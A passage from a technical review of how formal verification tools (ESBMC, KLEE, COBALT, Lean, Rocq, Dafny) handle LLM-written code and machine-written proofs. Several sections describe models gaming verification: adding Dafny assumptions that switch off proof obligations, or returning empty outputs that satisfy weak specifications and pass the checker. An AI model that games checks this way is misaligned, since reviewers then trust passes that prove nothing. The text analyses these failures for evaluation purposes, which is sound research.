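for (int d = 0; d < n - 1; ++d)
    /* compare x[d] with x[d+1] */
```

ESBMC's counterexample sets n to −2,147,483,648, the smallest `int`, so that `n - 1` overflows. Mahmud and colleagues present this as a fault that only ESBMC caught, though they note that the task excludes such an input. The alarm is false even if a user types that number, because the third line creates an array with n elements. For a negative n, a real C++ program stops there with an exception, before it reaches the subtraction. ESBMC's model of `vector` evidently lets the run continue.

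Some verdicts also depend on how busy the computer is. Two runs with identical settings disagreed on more than 500 programs. The researchers also tried a loop bound of 20 and a 120-second time limit on the programs as they were before editing. As in the FormAI-v2 sample, ESBMC found fewer violations with the higher bound (832 instead of 1,103) and decided fewer programs (16.8% instead of 21.7%).

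### A solver query without the path condition

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, report similarly high figures from a simpler method. They gave 500 prompts to each of seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts covered five security-sensitive areas: memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. Their tool, COBALT, flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 resulting pieces of code, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. They describe 1,055 of the findings as formally proven by the SMT solver Z3. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the company behind COBALT.

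COBALT doesn't run the program symbolically. It first searches the code for suspicious patterns, such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` without a guard against overflow. It then has Z3 check a formula for that pattern. An `int` usually takes four bytes, so the formula for this one is

4n mod 2³² < n,

where n can be any 32-bit number. One solution is n = 2³⁰ + 1. Four times this number is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4, so the program would get four bytes of memory for more than a billion numbers.

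This formula leaves out the path condition. Consider a function that rejects large requests first:

```c
int *make_buffer(unsigned n) {
    if (n > 1000)
        return NULL;
    return malloc(n * sizeof(int));
}
```

Every path to `malloc` has the condition n ≤ 1000. A symbolic execution engine would therefore check

n ≤ 1000 and 4n mod 2³² < n.

With n at most 1,000, 4n is at most 4,000 and never wraps around, so the second condition becomes 4n < n, which is false for every unsigned n. The combined formula therefore has no solution, and the overflow can't happen. COBALT's formula still has the solution 2³⁰ + 1 because it doesn't include the check. The tool avoids a false alarm only if its pattern search recognises the check as a guard. If the check is in the function that calls `make_buffer`, the search would have to find it there.

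Z3 also gives the same answer for every program with this pattern and element size, since the formula includes nothing else about the program. It proves a fact about 32-bit arithmetic, and only the pattern search connects that fact to the code. The formula also doesn't match most current computers. On a 64-bit machine, `sizeof` normally gives a 64-bit number, so C does the multiplication in 64 bits. Four times the largest unsigned 32-bit number fits in 64 bits, so the product wouldn't wrap around even without the check.

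Blain and Noiseux tested only seven findings by running code, and confirmed six. Four of these were memory problems in C: two heap overflows, one out-of-bounds read and one request for more memory than the sanitizer allows. The other two were a weak password hash and an SQL injection, neither of which involves integer overflow. Blain and Noiseux wrote the test harnesses themselves and used the solver's values as inputs, so the tests don't show whether a real caller could pass such values.

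Blain and Noiseux also compared COBALT with six established analysis tools, using 250 pieces of code from an earlier set of 50 prompts. The six tools together missed 88 of the 90 findings that Z3 had supposedly proved. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the other tools are structurally unable to detect this kind of overflow. But CodeQL, which found none of the 90, looks for a route from untrusted input to the dangerous operation, and may have reported nothing because it found none. Without an independent check of the 90 findings, the comparison can't show which tools were right.

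In another experiment, the models reviewed their own code from the group with Z3 findings and called it vulnerable in 70 of 89 cases. Blain and Noiseux take this as evidence that models can recognise faults they still write. But the experiment included no safe code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Telling the models to write secure code lowered the share that COBALT flagged from 64.8% to 60.8%. If the pattern search misses some guards, it would also miss some of the improvements.

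### KLEE and SeaHorn on generated code

None of these studies explored programs path by path, as KLEE does. The clearest use of KLEE on LLM-written code is Bai and Palit's comparison of C functions with their Rust translations. Their tool, RustAssure, found 11 bugs missed by Fluorine, an earlier tool that compares outputs on concrete inputs. Concrete outputs can also differ when nothing is wrong, for example because the two programs store the same data at different addresses. RustAssure avoids this problem by comparing formulas, but Rust's compiler adds integer overflow checks, so even a simple `cp += 40` produces different formulas in the two languages. RustAssure removes these checks before it compares the formulas.

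Abdelrazek and Lee ran deliberately faulty Rust functions in KLEE, so their results don't show how often models make such mistakes by accident. Chen and colleagues' tool KLEECopilot uses a language model to guide KLEE instead of using KLEE to check a model's code. The model marks lines that might be vulnerable, and KLEE explores paths towards those lines first. The researchers then replay the inputs KLEE generates on a version of the program with sanitizers, so a wrong guess by the model wastes time but isn't counted as a bug.

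*LARK* (2026) describes Volta, a tool that symbolically executes a generated GPU program and a reference version to decide whether they are equivalent. Volta treats the programs' numbers as exact real numbers, so it doesn't check for differences caused by rounding.

A limited search found no study that ran SeaHorn on programs written by a language model, and none that used KLEE to look for ordinary bugs in a large collection of such programs. In a table of ten verification tools that includes SeaHorn, Dantas and colleagues list only ESBMC as having a published link to language models as of 2025.

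## Machine-written proofs instead of path exploration

Many of ESBMC's checks on generated programs timed out. A proof built on loop invariants avoids much of the search that causes such timeouts, because it covers every iteration of a loop at once. An expert used to have to write such a proof, but in October and November 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published proofs, written by language models, about widely used software. The difficulty is now in finding the invariants and completing proofs that run to hundreds of thousands of lines, rather than in path explosion.

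### One round of `strip` in a proof assistant

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq have a small core, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof. For the repaired `strip`, the central step of the memory-safety proof is short enough to write out in Lean:

```lean
theorem strip_round (c j : Nat) (h : j ≤ 8) :
    (if c = 32 ∨ j = 8 then j else j + 1) ≤ 8 := by
  split <;> omega
```

Here `c` is the next character and 32 is the code for a space. The theorem is that if `j` is at most 8 before a round, it is still at most 8 afterwards. The last line is the proof, in which `split` separates the two outcomes of the `if` and `omega` proves the arithmetic in each.

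A proof about the compiled program involves far more detail. On RISC-V, an open processor design, the loop of the repaired function could look like this:

```asm
loop: beq  a2, a1, done   # i == n: leave the loop
      add  t0, a0, a2     # address of in[i]
      lbu  t1, 0(t0)      # load the character
      addi a2, a2, 1      # i++
      beq  t1, t2, loop   # it is a space (t2 = 32)
      beq  a3, t3, loop   # out is full (t3 = 8)
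      add  t4, sp, a3     # address of out[j]
      sb   t1, 0(t4)      # write the character
      addi a3, a3, 1      # j++
      j    loop
```

The array `out` is now just eight bytes of memory starting at the address in `sp`. The invariant still has to limit `j`, which is in `a3`, to the range 0 to 8. It also has to state that `t2` holds 32 and `t3` holds 8, that `sp` has not changed, that the program may read the n bytes starting at `a0`, and that the return address is intact.

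The proof starts at `loop` with unknown values that satisfy all of this. It passes up to three branches and ends in one of four ways: the text is finished, the character is a space, `out` is full, or the function has kept the character. In the last three cases, the proof must show that the invariant holds again at `loop`.

These four cases also cover a text of 64 million characters, for which a bounded model checker would need 64 million copies of the loop.

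The invariant for `strip` is easy to find, but one for a file parser may have to describe nested records, buffers that grow while the program runs, and the memory allocator's bookkeeping. The proof needs an invariant for every loop, including those in the library functions the program calls.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

The larger of the two projects appears in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a report on joint work with the company Theorem. Instead of inventing properties, the researchers took them from existing fuzz tests. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, holds such tests for many libraries. Each test has an entry point, a function that receives arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library. For `strip`, it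 could be:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    strip((const char *)data, (int)size);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer running with a sanitizer would soon find the overflow in the original function. If it finds nothing in the repaired function, it has still tried only a tiny share of the possible input texts. But its entry point can already serve as the harness for a proof.

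The next step replaces "the fuzzer found no failure" with a theorem about the compiled program:

for every input shorter than 64 MB, every run of the program exits normally.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. Taken literally, it also excludes endless loops, which no fuzzer can rule out by running the program. But a program can write past the end of an array and still exit normally, because compiled code keeps no record of where the array ends. A theorem that rules this out needs another source for the array's limits, such as sanitizer checks compiled into the program.

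To state the theorem precisely, the researchers also needed a mathematical model of what each RISC-V instruction does, how Linux handles the program's requests, and how much memory is available. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it against the theorem. Claude also patched bugs found during this work, so some of the proofs seem to apply to the corrected programs and not to the versions people had installed.

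### 239 proofs in 180 million lines

In a few weeks, Claude proved the theorem for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or 33 lines per instruction.

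Experts writing proofs by hand have produced far less. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, at 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, and that of the C compiler CompCert at 42,000 lines and three person-years. At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates the labor saved, because people have good reason to keep their proofs short and the seL4 and CompCert proofs establish much more than the absence of crashes. Still, no team of experts could have written proofs for 123 libraries in a few weeks.

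Trying to prove the programs safe also uncovered bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A fuzzer may never generate an input that triggers such an error, but a proof can't be completed until the error is fixed or the theorem excludes it.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, around one in thirty of those in OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic counts roughly 7,000 entry points across about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects in an account of its tests of hacking ability. The 239 include only targets where Claude succeeded. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes. Anyone can check the published proofs by running them through Rocq, so accepting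 them doesn't require trust in Claude.

The property "no crash" misses many bugs. The repaired `strip` satisfies it but silently drops the ninth letter. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs in real software rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Two smaller parts of the project with Theorem went beyond checking for crashes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

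The other is closer to the problem of generated code, because AI wrote both the program and the proof. The program is an interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust. The proof that its behaviour matches that of CPython, the standard interpreter, uses Verus, a verifier for Rust that passes most of the reasoning to an SMT solver. Tools of this type still need hints, which a language model can write instead of the user. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), which covers a similar verifier, lists loop invariants among the annotations that users often have to add, and describes them as a barrier for most developers.

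The researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences all came from known edge cases. Such testing makes sense because Python has no precise written definition, as Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython*. In their own project, they had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against real Python and prove theorems about it. So far this has produced 4,071 accepted functions, 613,318 lines of Lean and 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. But the theorems are about the copies, and only tests connect a copy to the C code. The proofs for the OSS-Fuzz libraries don't have this gap, since they are about the compiled program itself.

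### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind presented a project with fewer programs and far stronger properties. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe proofs about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They proved four properties of the way two people set up a conversation and keep changing its keys:

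| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | An outsider can't learn the keys that the two sides agree on at the start |
| Authentication | A message that appears to come from the other person does come from them |
| Forward secrecy | Someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages |
| Post-compromise security | After a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once both sides have renewed their keys |

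A messaging program that sent everything unencrypted could satisfy "no crash" but would violate handshake secrecy. The secrecy properties are also harder to test, because a crash shows up in a single run, while secrecy depends on everything an attacker could do with the messages. An engine like KLEE has no built-in check for secrecy.

A human-guided agent wrote the specifications in Lean, and autonomous agents then wrote the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, or 250 for each of the roughly 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines are the specifications and a description of AArch64, the instruction set of most phones. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the size of the proofs more loosely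 as over three million lines.

The kernel doesn't check whether those 26,000 lines describe the right properties or the real processor. It also has to be free of bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear to have been checked.

*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that DeepMind also tested whether the system could detect faults by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Both times, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. Such a proof is more useful than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which may only mean that the agents weren't good enough. Two bugs are too few to estimate how often the system would succeed.

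EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal. Within that scope, the proof applies to the library's unmodified code. Schock reports that the work took four weeks.

### Threads, linking and real processors

The OSS-Fuzz proofs assume a program with a single thread, so they don't exclude data races. They also assume static linking, where one file contains all the code that will run. Most programs link dynamically, loading shared libraries when they start, and a different build of a library may contain instructions that the proof didn't cover. The theorem is about a model of the processor, so a hardware fault can still break a program with a valid proof.

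The proofs cover only RISC-V programs. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, linked dynamically with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs used musl, a much simpler one. If Claude fixes a bug in the source code, x86 users benefit too, but the proof doesn't carry over to the x86 program because its instructions are different.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to close this gap. The security companies Zellic and V12 started work in mid-September and, by the end of October, had a machine-checked Lean proof about complete runs of an x86 program linked with glibc. Such a program is much harder to verify than a RISC-V program linked with musl. For example, musl's RISC-V version of `strcmp`, the C function that compares two strings, has 14 instructions and four jumps,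 while the version glibc selects for the x86 processor in question has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. A simple C program also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own first line with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V.

The theorem is that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. It allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, but restricts what the program may do before crashing. It also assumes one specific processor model, a kernel that never refuses certain memory requests, and no outside interference. Zellic has dealt with the x86 and glibc half of Anthropic's caveat but not the other half, because the program is still single-threaded and statically linked.

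### Symbolic execution inside a proof

The proof for one round of `strip` in machine code was a small symbolic execution that stopped when it reached the invariant again at the end of the round, instead of following the path into the next round.

Proofs about machine code usually work this way, because the model defines a program's behaviour one instruction at a time. All three projects therefore probably contain symbolic execution in this narrow sense, but they don't appear to rely on an engine like KLEE. EconoTimes and OpenNET describe Claude writing proofs and Rocq checking them, with no path search in between. The paper on AlphaProof Code has a chapter on "symbolic proofs", but the term comes from cryptography, where it means assuming encryption is unbreakable instead of calculating an attacker's chances of breaking it.

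Galois' *Applying GPT-4 to SAW Formal Verification* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 wrote a complete memory-safety proof script for salsa20, an encryption program. The verification tool, SAW, executes the code symbolically and sends the resulting formulas to solvers, so GPT-4 only had to write the script.

Symbolic execution is slower inside a proof assistant, because the kernel has to check a proof of every step, while KLEE only has to compute the next state. According to slides from Lean (2026), programs that turn code and specifications into proof obligations have not scaled well so far in either Rocq or Lean.

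### Cost and usefulness compared with KLEE and bounded checking

| | KLEE | Bounded model checking | Machine-written proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A harness | A harness and loop bounds | A theorem and a model of the machine, which other programs can share |
| Cost per program | About an hour of computing in the 2008 tests | Seconds to minutes per function in aws-c-common | Hundreds of thousands of lines of proof for a compiled library test |
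| A pass covers | The finished paths | Runs within the bound, or every allowed run if unwinding assertions pass | Every run that meets the assumptions |
| If there is a bug | An input that a programmer can replay | A counterexample, possibly one that real callers can't produce | A proof that fails, or sometimes a proof that the program is faulty |
| After a change | Run it again | Run it again, perhaps with a higher bound | Repair the proof and check it again |

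The older methods take engineers' time as well as computing time. Each harness for aws-c-common took an engineer roughly two working days to write, though tools such as AutoSOUP have since greatly reduced that effort.

R2C2's C-to-Rust proofs suggest that the time needed for a machine-written proof may grow faster than the length of the code. The image-compression library had 24 times as many lines as the average test program but took 51 times as long, at about 16 lines an hour. One library is not enough to establish a trend, but at that speed, a team that generates thousands of lines a day would have to run many agents at once to prove all of them.

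Path exploration remains the simpler method for finding a bug. KLEE stops at the overflow in `strip` and saves a nine-letter text that triggers it. In a proof, the same error appears as a step that fails. If we remove the check for a full array from the Lean theorem above, `omega` can no longer prove it, because `j` = 8 would become 9. That failure alone doesn't show that the program is faulty, because the invariant might be too weak, or `j` might never reach 8 in a real run. To confirm the bug, a person or another agent has to find eight letters that bring `j` to 8 and a ninth that overflows the array.

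Code that changes every day is the hardest case for machine-code proofs. Even if the source hasn't changed, a new compiler version can move `j` to a different register and invalidate proof steps that mention `a3`. The theorem stays the same, so an agent can try to repair the proof without help, but it has to do so for every release. Source-level proofs, such as those for the Rust interpreter, don't mention registers, so they remain valid after recompilation, but they require trusting the compiler.

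Repairing proofs used to require experts. Category Labs, a blockchain developer, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 on a Rocq proof that accepted transactions can always pay their fees, at a time when it found coding agents much less effective. If an agent can do such work overnight, the decision to prove code depends more on price than on available staff. Parsers and encryption libraries can justify a high price because they change slowly and run on millions of machines. For a function that an LLM may rewrite tomorrow, a KLEE run or a bounded check is usually a better use of the money. Even when proofs are cheaper, people still have to work on the specifications and models, which LLMs can't settle by themselves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that these have already become the bottleneck.

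## What a pass or an alarm says about a generated program

When a verifier passes a generated program, it establishes that a stated property holds under stated assumptions. A reviewer who concludes that the program is fit to use also relies on five premises:

- The harness allows every input the program will receive.
- The tool's models of libraries, the operating system and the hardware match the real ones.
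- The loop bound or invariant covers every run.
- The tool has no bug that affects the result.
- The property captures what matters to the program's users.

The conclusion depends on all five conditions, and each has failed in real projects. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each one and the doubts are independent, they can be only 77% sure that all five hold.

### One line of a harness

A KLEE harness for `strip` could contain these lines:

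```c
char in[20];
int n;
klee_make_symbolic(in, sizeof in, "in");
klee_make_symbolic(&n, sizeof n, "n");
klee_assume((n >= 0) & (n <= 20));
strip(in, n);
```

The call to `klee_assume` limits `n` to lengths that fit the array `in`. The code of `strip` contains no such link, so the result depends on this line:

| Lengths the harness allows | Original `strip` | Repaired `strip` |
|---|---|---|
| Any `int` | Overflow of `out`, and a read past the end of `in` | Read past the end of `in` |
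| 0 to 8 | No error | No error |
| 0 to 20 | Overflow of `out` | No error |

The read past the end of `in` is a false alarm, since no proper caller would pass a length of 21 with a 20-character text. A reviewer who dismisses it could easily also dismiss the real overflow reported next to it.

The range from 0 to 8 is more dangerous, because the original function passes with it. An overly narrow harness also hid the wrong assertion in AWS's multiplication proof.

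Generated code may not yet have a caller to show which inputs are realistic. If the same model writes the function and the harness, it can make the same mistake in both, such as using an eight-element array in the function and limiting inputs to eight characters in the harness.

### Models that write the harness, or avoid it

Abdelrazek and Lee's experiment with vulnerable Rust code shows how much a generated harness can determine the result. For each of the 31 incomplete snippets, they had one model plan the analysis, another look for vulnerabilities, a third write compilable functions and a fourth choose KLEE's settings. The generated code compiled for 28 snippets, and a ready-made template replaced it for the other three. When a single model worked alone, its code compiled for 58% of the snippets.

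One snippet comes from a queue library that frees a buffer incorrectly. One of the functions the model wrote for it writes to a buffer without checking the position. The harness passes this function a 128-byte buffer and a position that can be anything below 10,000, so KLEE is bound to find an error there, whatever the queue library does. This snippet produced 752 of the 1,206 reported errors.

The system missed five of the 31 snippets (16%). Its false-alarm rate is unknown, because every snippet was vulnerable.

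*SYMLIFT* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, SymLift, that needs no harness because it doesn't run the code. A language model translates a C function into a simplified form of LLVM's intermediate code. A parser extracts facts from the translation, such as which comparison protects which array access, and fixed rules report unprotected dangerous operations. In one example, a function checks that an index is below the number of entries but not that it is at least 0. SymLift reports the missing check, but can't establish whether any caller passes a negative index.

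The researchers tested a small model trained for this task and four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. The second test set, MegaVul, contains functions from real projects. Fewer than 1% of these functions compile on their own.

| Test set | Vulnerable cases | Missed with the trained model | Missed with general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormAI programs | 1,200 | 6.4% | 23–37% |
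| MegaVul functions | 1,171 | 14.1% | 82–86% |

FormAI's labels come from ESBMC, which sometimes raises false alarms, so a miss on FormAI means only that SymLift disagreed with ESBMC. On MegaVul, 98% of the trained system's alarms were correct, but only 200 of the 1,371 functions had no known vulnerability. In ordinary code, where most functions have no vulnerability, a larger share of alarms would probably be false.

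SymLift can also miss a fault because the translation is wrong. One MegaVul function looks up an object and checks that the result isn't null, then repeats the lookup and uses the new result unchecked. The model left the second lookup out of its translation, so the check on the first result seemed to protect the later use. Another translation hit its length limit before it reached the faulty division. Chen and colleagues warn that the lack of an alarm after such a failure doesn't show that the code is safe.

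### Libraries, runtimes and operating systems

A wrong model of a library or the operating system can cause a false alarm or a wrong pass. For example, ESBMC's model of the C++ `vector` caused a false alarm on one of Gemma's programs.

A wrong assumption about the environment also undermined a proof about lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a weekend experiment in which a Claude agent attacked the library with fuzzers and other tools. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up if it learned the code was verified. In over 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

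It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around:

(2⁶⁴ − 1 + 24) mod 2⁶⁴ = 23.

The program allocates a 23-byte buffer and then tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into it. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this if the size listed for its contents is huge. The proofs about lean-zip were valid, but they assumed that the runtime was correct.

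A proof about the compiled program, like Anthropic's no-crash proofs, would also have to cover the runtime, but it would still rely on a model of the processor and operating system.

Language models can replace some hand-written models of the environment. *Agentic Concolic Execution*, the paper on ConcoLLMic, reports 115–233% higher code coverage than KLEE and similar tools on 12 real programs. But in the comparison with Gordian, ConcoLLMic covered less code than KLEE on the larger programs. Higher coverage helps to find bugs, but a pass would depend on the language model describing the environment correctly.

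### Runs beyond the bound and assumed invariants

ESBMC's pass for Gemma's "Divisor Subtraction" program covered only ten rounds of a loop whose counter overflows after more than two billion. A proof by loop invariant covers every round, but only if it establishes the invariant instead of assuming it. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified but Vacuous* that Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has markers that switch off parts of a proof. A model asked to prove the original `strip` safe could add, before every write, the assumption that `j` is below 8, and the verifier would accept the result. A reviewer should therefore search a generated proof for assumptions before trusting the verdict.

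### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs with bugs of their own. The FormAI programs exposed a fault in ESBMC's k-induction that could make it wrongly pass a program. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that in December 2026 Anthropic reported a previously undisclosed bug in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

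Wrong passes are harder to notice than false alarms. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, explain why for Alive2, which checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a function's behaviour. Every alarm from Alive2 points to a bug in either the compiler or Alive2, so developers can examine it. To find a missed alarm, they need two functions that should match but don't, and the LLVM compiler rarely produces such a pair. Regehr and Livinskii therefore generated random functions, changed each one slightly, ran both versions and kept only the pairs with different results. If Alive2 passes one of these pairs, it has missed an alarm.

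Reviewers can test their own checks in a similar way. After the repaired `strip` passes, they can delete the condition `j != 8` and run the same harness again. If the tool still finds no overflow, the harness, the bound or the tool is at fault, and the earlier pass is no evidence that the repair worked. Finding the planted bug doesn't prove that the tool would find others.

### Accepted proofs of almost nothing

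A correct tool can also prove a property that has little to do with what the user wanted. This Dafny method should remove the spaces from a text `s`:

```dafny
method Strip(s: string) returns (r: string)
{
    r := "";
}
```

Dafny accepts it, although it always returns an empty text. Dafny checks that the code terminates and makes no invalid accesses, but checks the result only if the method has a postcondition, which Dafny marks with the word `ensures`. Some postconditions would catch the mistake:

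| Postcondition | Dafny's verdict on the empty result | Names a function from a separate specification? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts | No |
| `' ' !in r` (no spaces remain) | Accepts | No |
| `forall c :: c in s && c != ' ' ==> c in r` (every non-space character appears) | Rejects | No |
| `Good(s, r)`, where `Good` is always true | Accepts | Yes |
| `r == NonSpaces(s)`, where `NonSpaces` lists the characters to keep | Rejects | Yes |

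Vempaty and colleagues used the question in the last column as a quick automatic test of programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote using a method from Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025). On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs (99.1%). Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and 1.9% had one that named a function from the specification. Results were similar on two harder sets of tasks, where 2.3% and 2.7% passed the test.

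The test can reject a useful postcondition and accept an empty one (third and fourth rows of the table), so 1.9% isn't the share of meaningful proofs. Ordinary tests give more direct evidence. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed an extended set of tests, so at least 355 of those that Dafny had accepted (22%) were wrong. Vempaty and colleagues blame the example in the prompt, rather than the model or the method, because it had no postcondition and the model followed it.

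They then tested their own system, which requires every part of a program to refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures could come from the translation into Rust or from the tests.

The system's specifications were often faulty even when the code worked. On the second set of tasks, 1,316 programs were fully verified and passed the hidden tests. The researchers checked each program's input conditions, code and proof, and whether its postcondition accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 (41%) passed all the checks.

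A specification can fail in ways that are hard to see. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives the example of a task to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required that, for every number x,

x is in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result.

A language model returned the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. The specification required that, for every x, x is in the result if and only if it occurs there exactly once. An empty list satisfies this because both halves of the condition are false for every x. The intended requirement was presumably that every number in the input occur exactly once in the result.

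Contradictory assumptions also make a proof empty. If a harness for `strip` requires `n` to be both below 8 and above 8, no input remains and every property holds. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports such a case in a Lean version of a formula from a mathematical reference work. The Lean version seemed faithful to the original when translated back into ordinary language, but two of its assumptions contradicted each other. This can be detected by replacing the statement to be proved with an arbitrary one and checking the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the statement. The equivalent in a C harness is to add `assert(0)` just before the call to `strip`. This assertion should fail, and if it passes, the harness allows no inputs.

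### Bugs that break no general rule

Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, distinguishes universal properties, such as memory safety, from properties specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A program-specific property is easy to leave out.

One of lean-zip's main theorems is that decompressing a compressed text of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. A program that didn't compress at all would satisfy this theorem too, though lean-zip's other proofs also cover the compression format. Nobody had stated any property for the code that reads ZIP archives. That code reads the size of the contents from the file and requests that much memory without comparing that number with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive whose listed size is several exabytes crashes the program, while the ordinary `unzip` command rejects such a file. kirancodes.me compares this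 to the C compiler CompCert, where an earlier study found bugs only in the unverified parts.

A crash is easier to notice than a logic bug such as the dropped ninth letter, so Anthropic looked for memory corruption in earlier work on finding vulnerabilities with Claude.

Anthropic's December 2026 study tested how well language models find such bugs. Pogorelec describes a benchmark of 21 known logic bugs in four projects, including the database SQLite and the compression library zstd. Claude Mythos 5 received the code from before each fix and tried to find an input for which the old and fixed versions gave different results. In half the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the code violated.

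| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing assisted by the model | 0 | 1 |

The rule helped the methods based on reading a lot. It helped symbolic execution much less, because the model found all 13 bugs before the engine ran. Newer models also need less help. Given only the code, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by review, compared with five for Claude Opus 4.5.

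All four projects are well-known software, and a model may be able to infer what they should do from their documentation or from similar programs. A generated program may have no documentation except a vague prompt. In that case, reading the code won't show whether `strip` was supposed to keep the ninth letter.

### Conditions generated from dangerous calls

Proof-carrying code completion keeps the model from choosing an empty property. The user selects a kind of failure to rule out, such as opening files outside a certain folder. A fixed program then generates a condition for every dangerous call, in this case that the path stays inside the folder. The model must supply a proof of each condition along with the code, and the user's computer checks the proofs.

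In `strip`, the dangerous operation would be the write to `out[j]`, and the condition would be 0 ≤ `j` < 8, which the original function would fail. A model couldn't avoid this condition by leaving out a postcondition, because it comes from the write itself.

A model could still satisfy the condition by never writing anything, like the Dafny method above. This approach can prevent one kind of harm, but it doesn't show that the code is useful. It also depends on a complete list of dangerous operations. If the list omits one way of opening a file, the model can open files that way without proof.

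### Whether cheap proofs can replace review

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would prefer generated code with such a proof to handwritten code. He considers proofs an especially good task for language models because a checker rejects any invalid step, so made-up reasoning does no harm.

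The lean-zip experiment supports part of this argument, since 105 million runs produced no memory error in the verified code. Kleppmann acknowledges that the difficulty will move to the specification. He expects this to be manageable, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and AI could help translate between English and formal language.

Results from Vempaty and colleagues suggest that this last step is riskier than he expects, at least with Claude Opus 4.7. If a model writes the program, the specification and the proof, the checker confirms only that the three agree. The formula in *Beyond LLM Judge* also shows that a formal statement can be empty even when its translation back into English looks right.

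The value of a pass depends largely on whether the specification is easier to judge than the code. For a sorting program it clearly is, since "the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input" covers every sorting algorithm. For `strip`, a definition of `NonSpaces` is about as long as the C loop, so reading it instead saves little time, though it has no fixed-size array to overflow. A language model often starts from a few sentences of English rather than the precise, human-written program that a compiler translates. This difference limits the comparison behind Kleppmann's hope that developers will ignore generated code as they now ignore a compiler's machine code.

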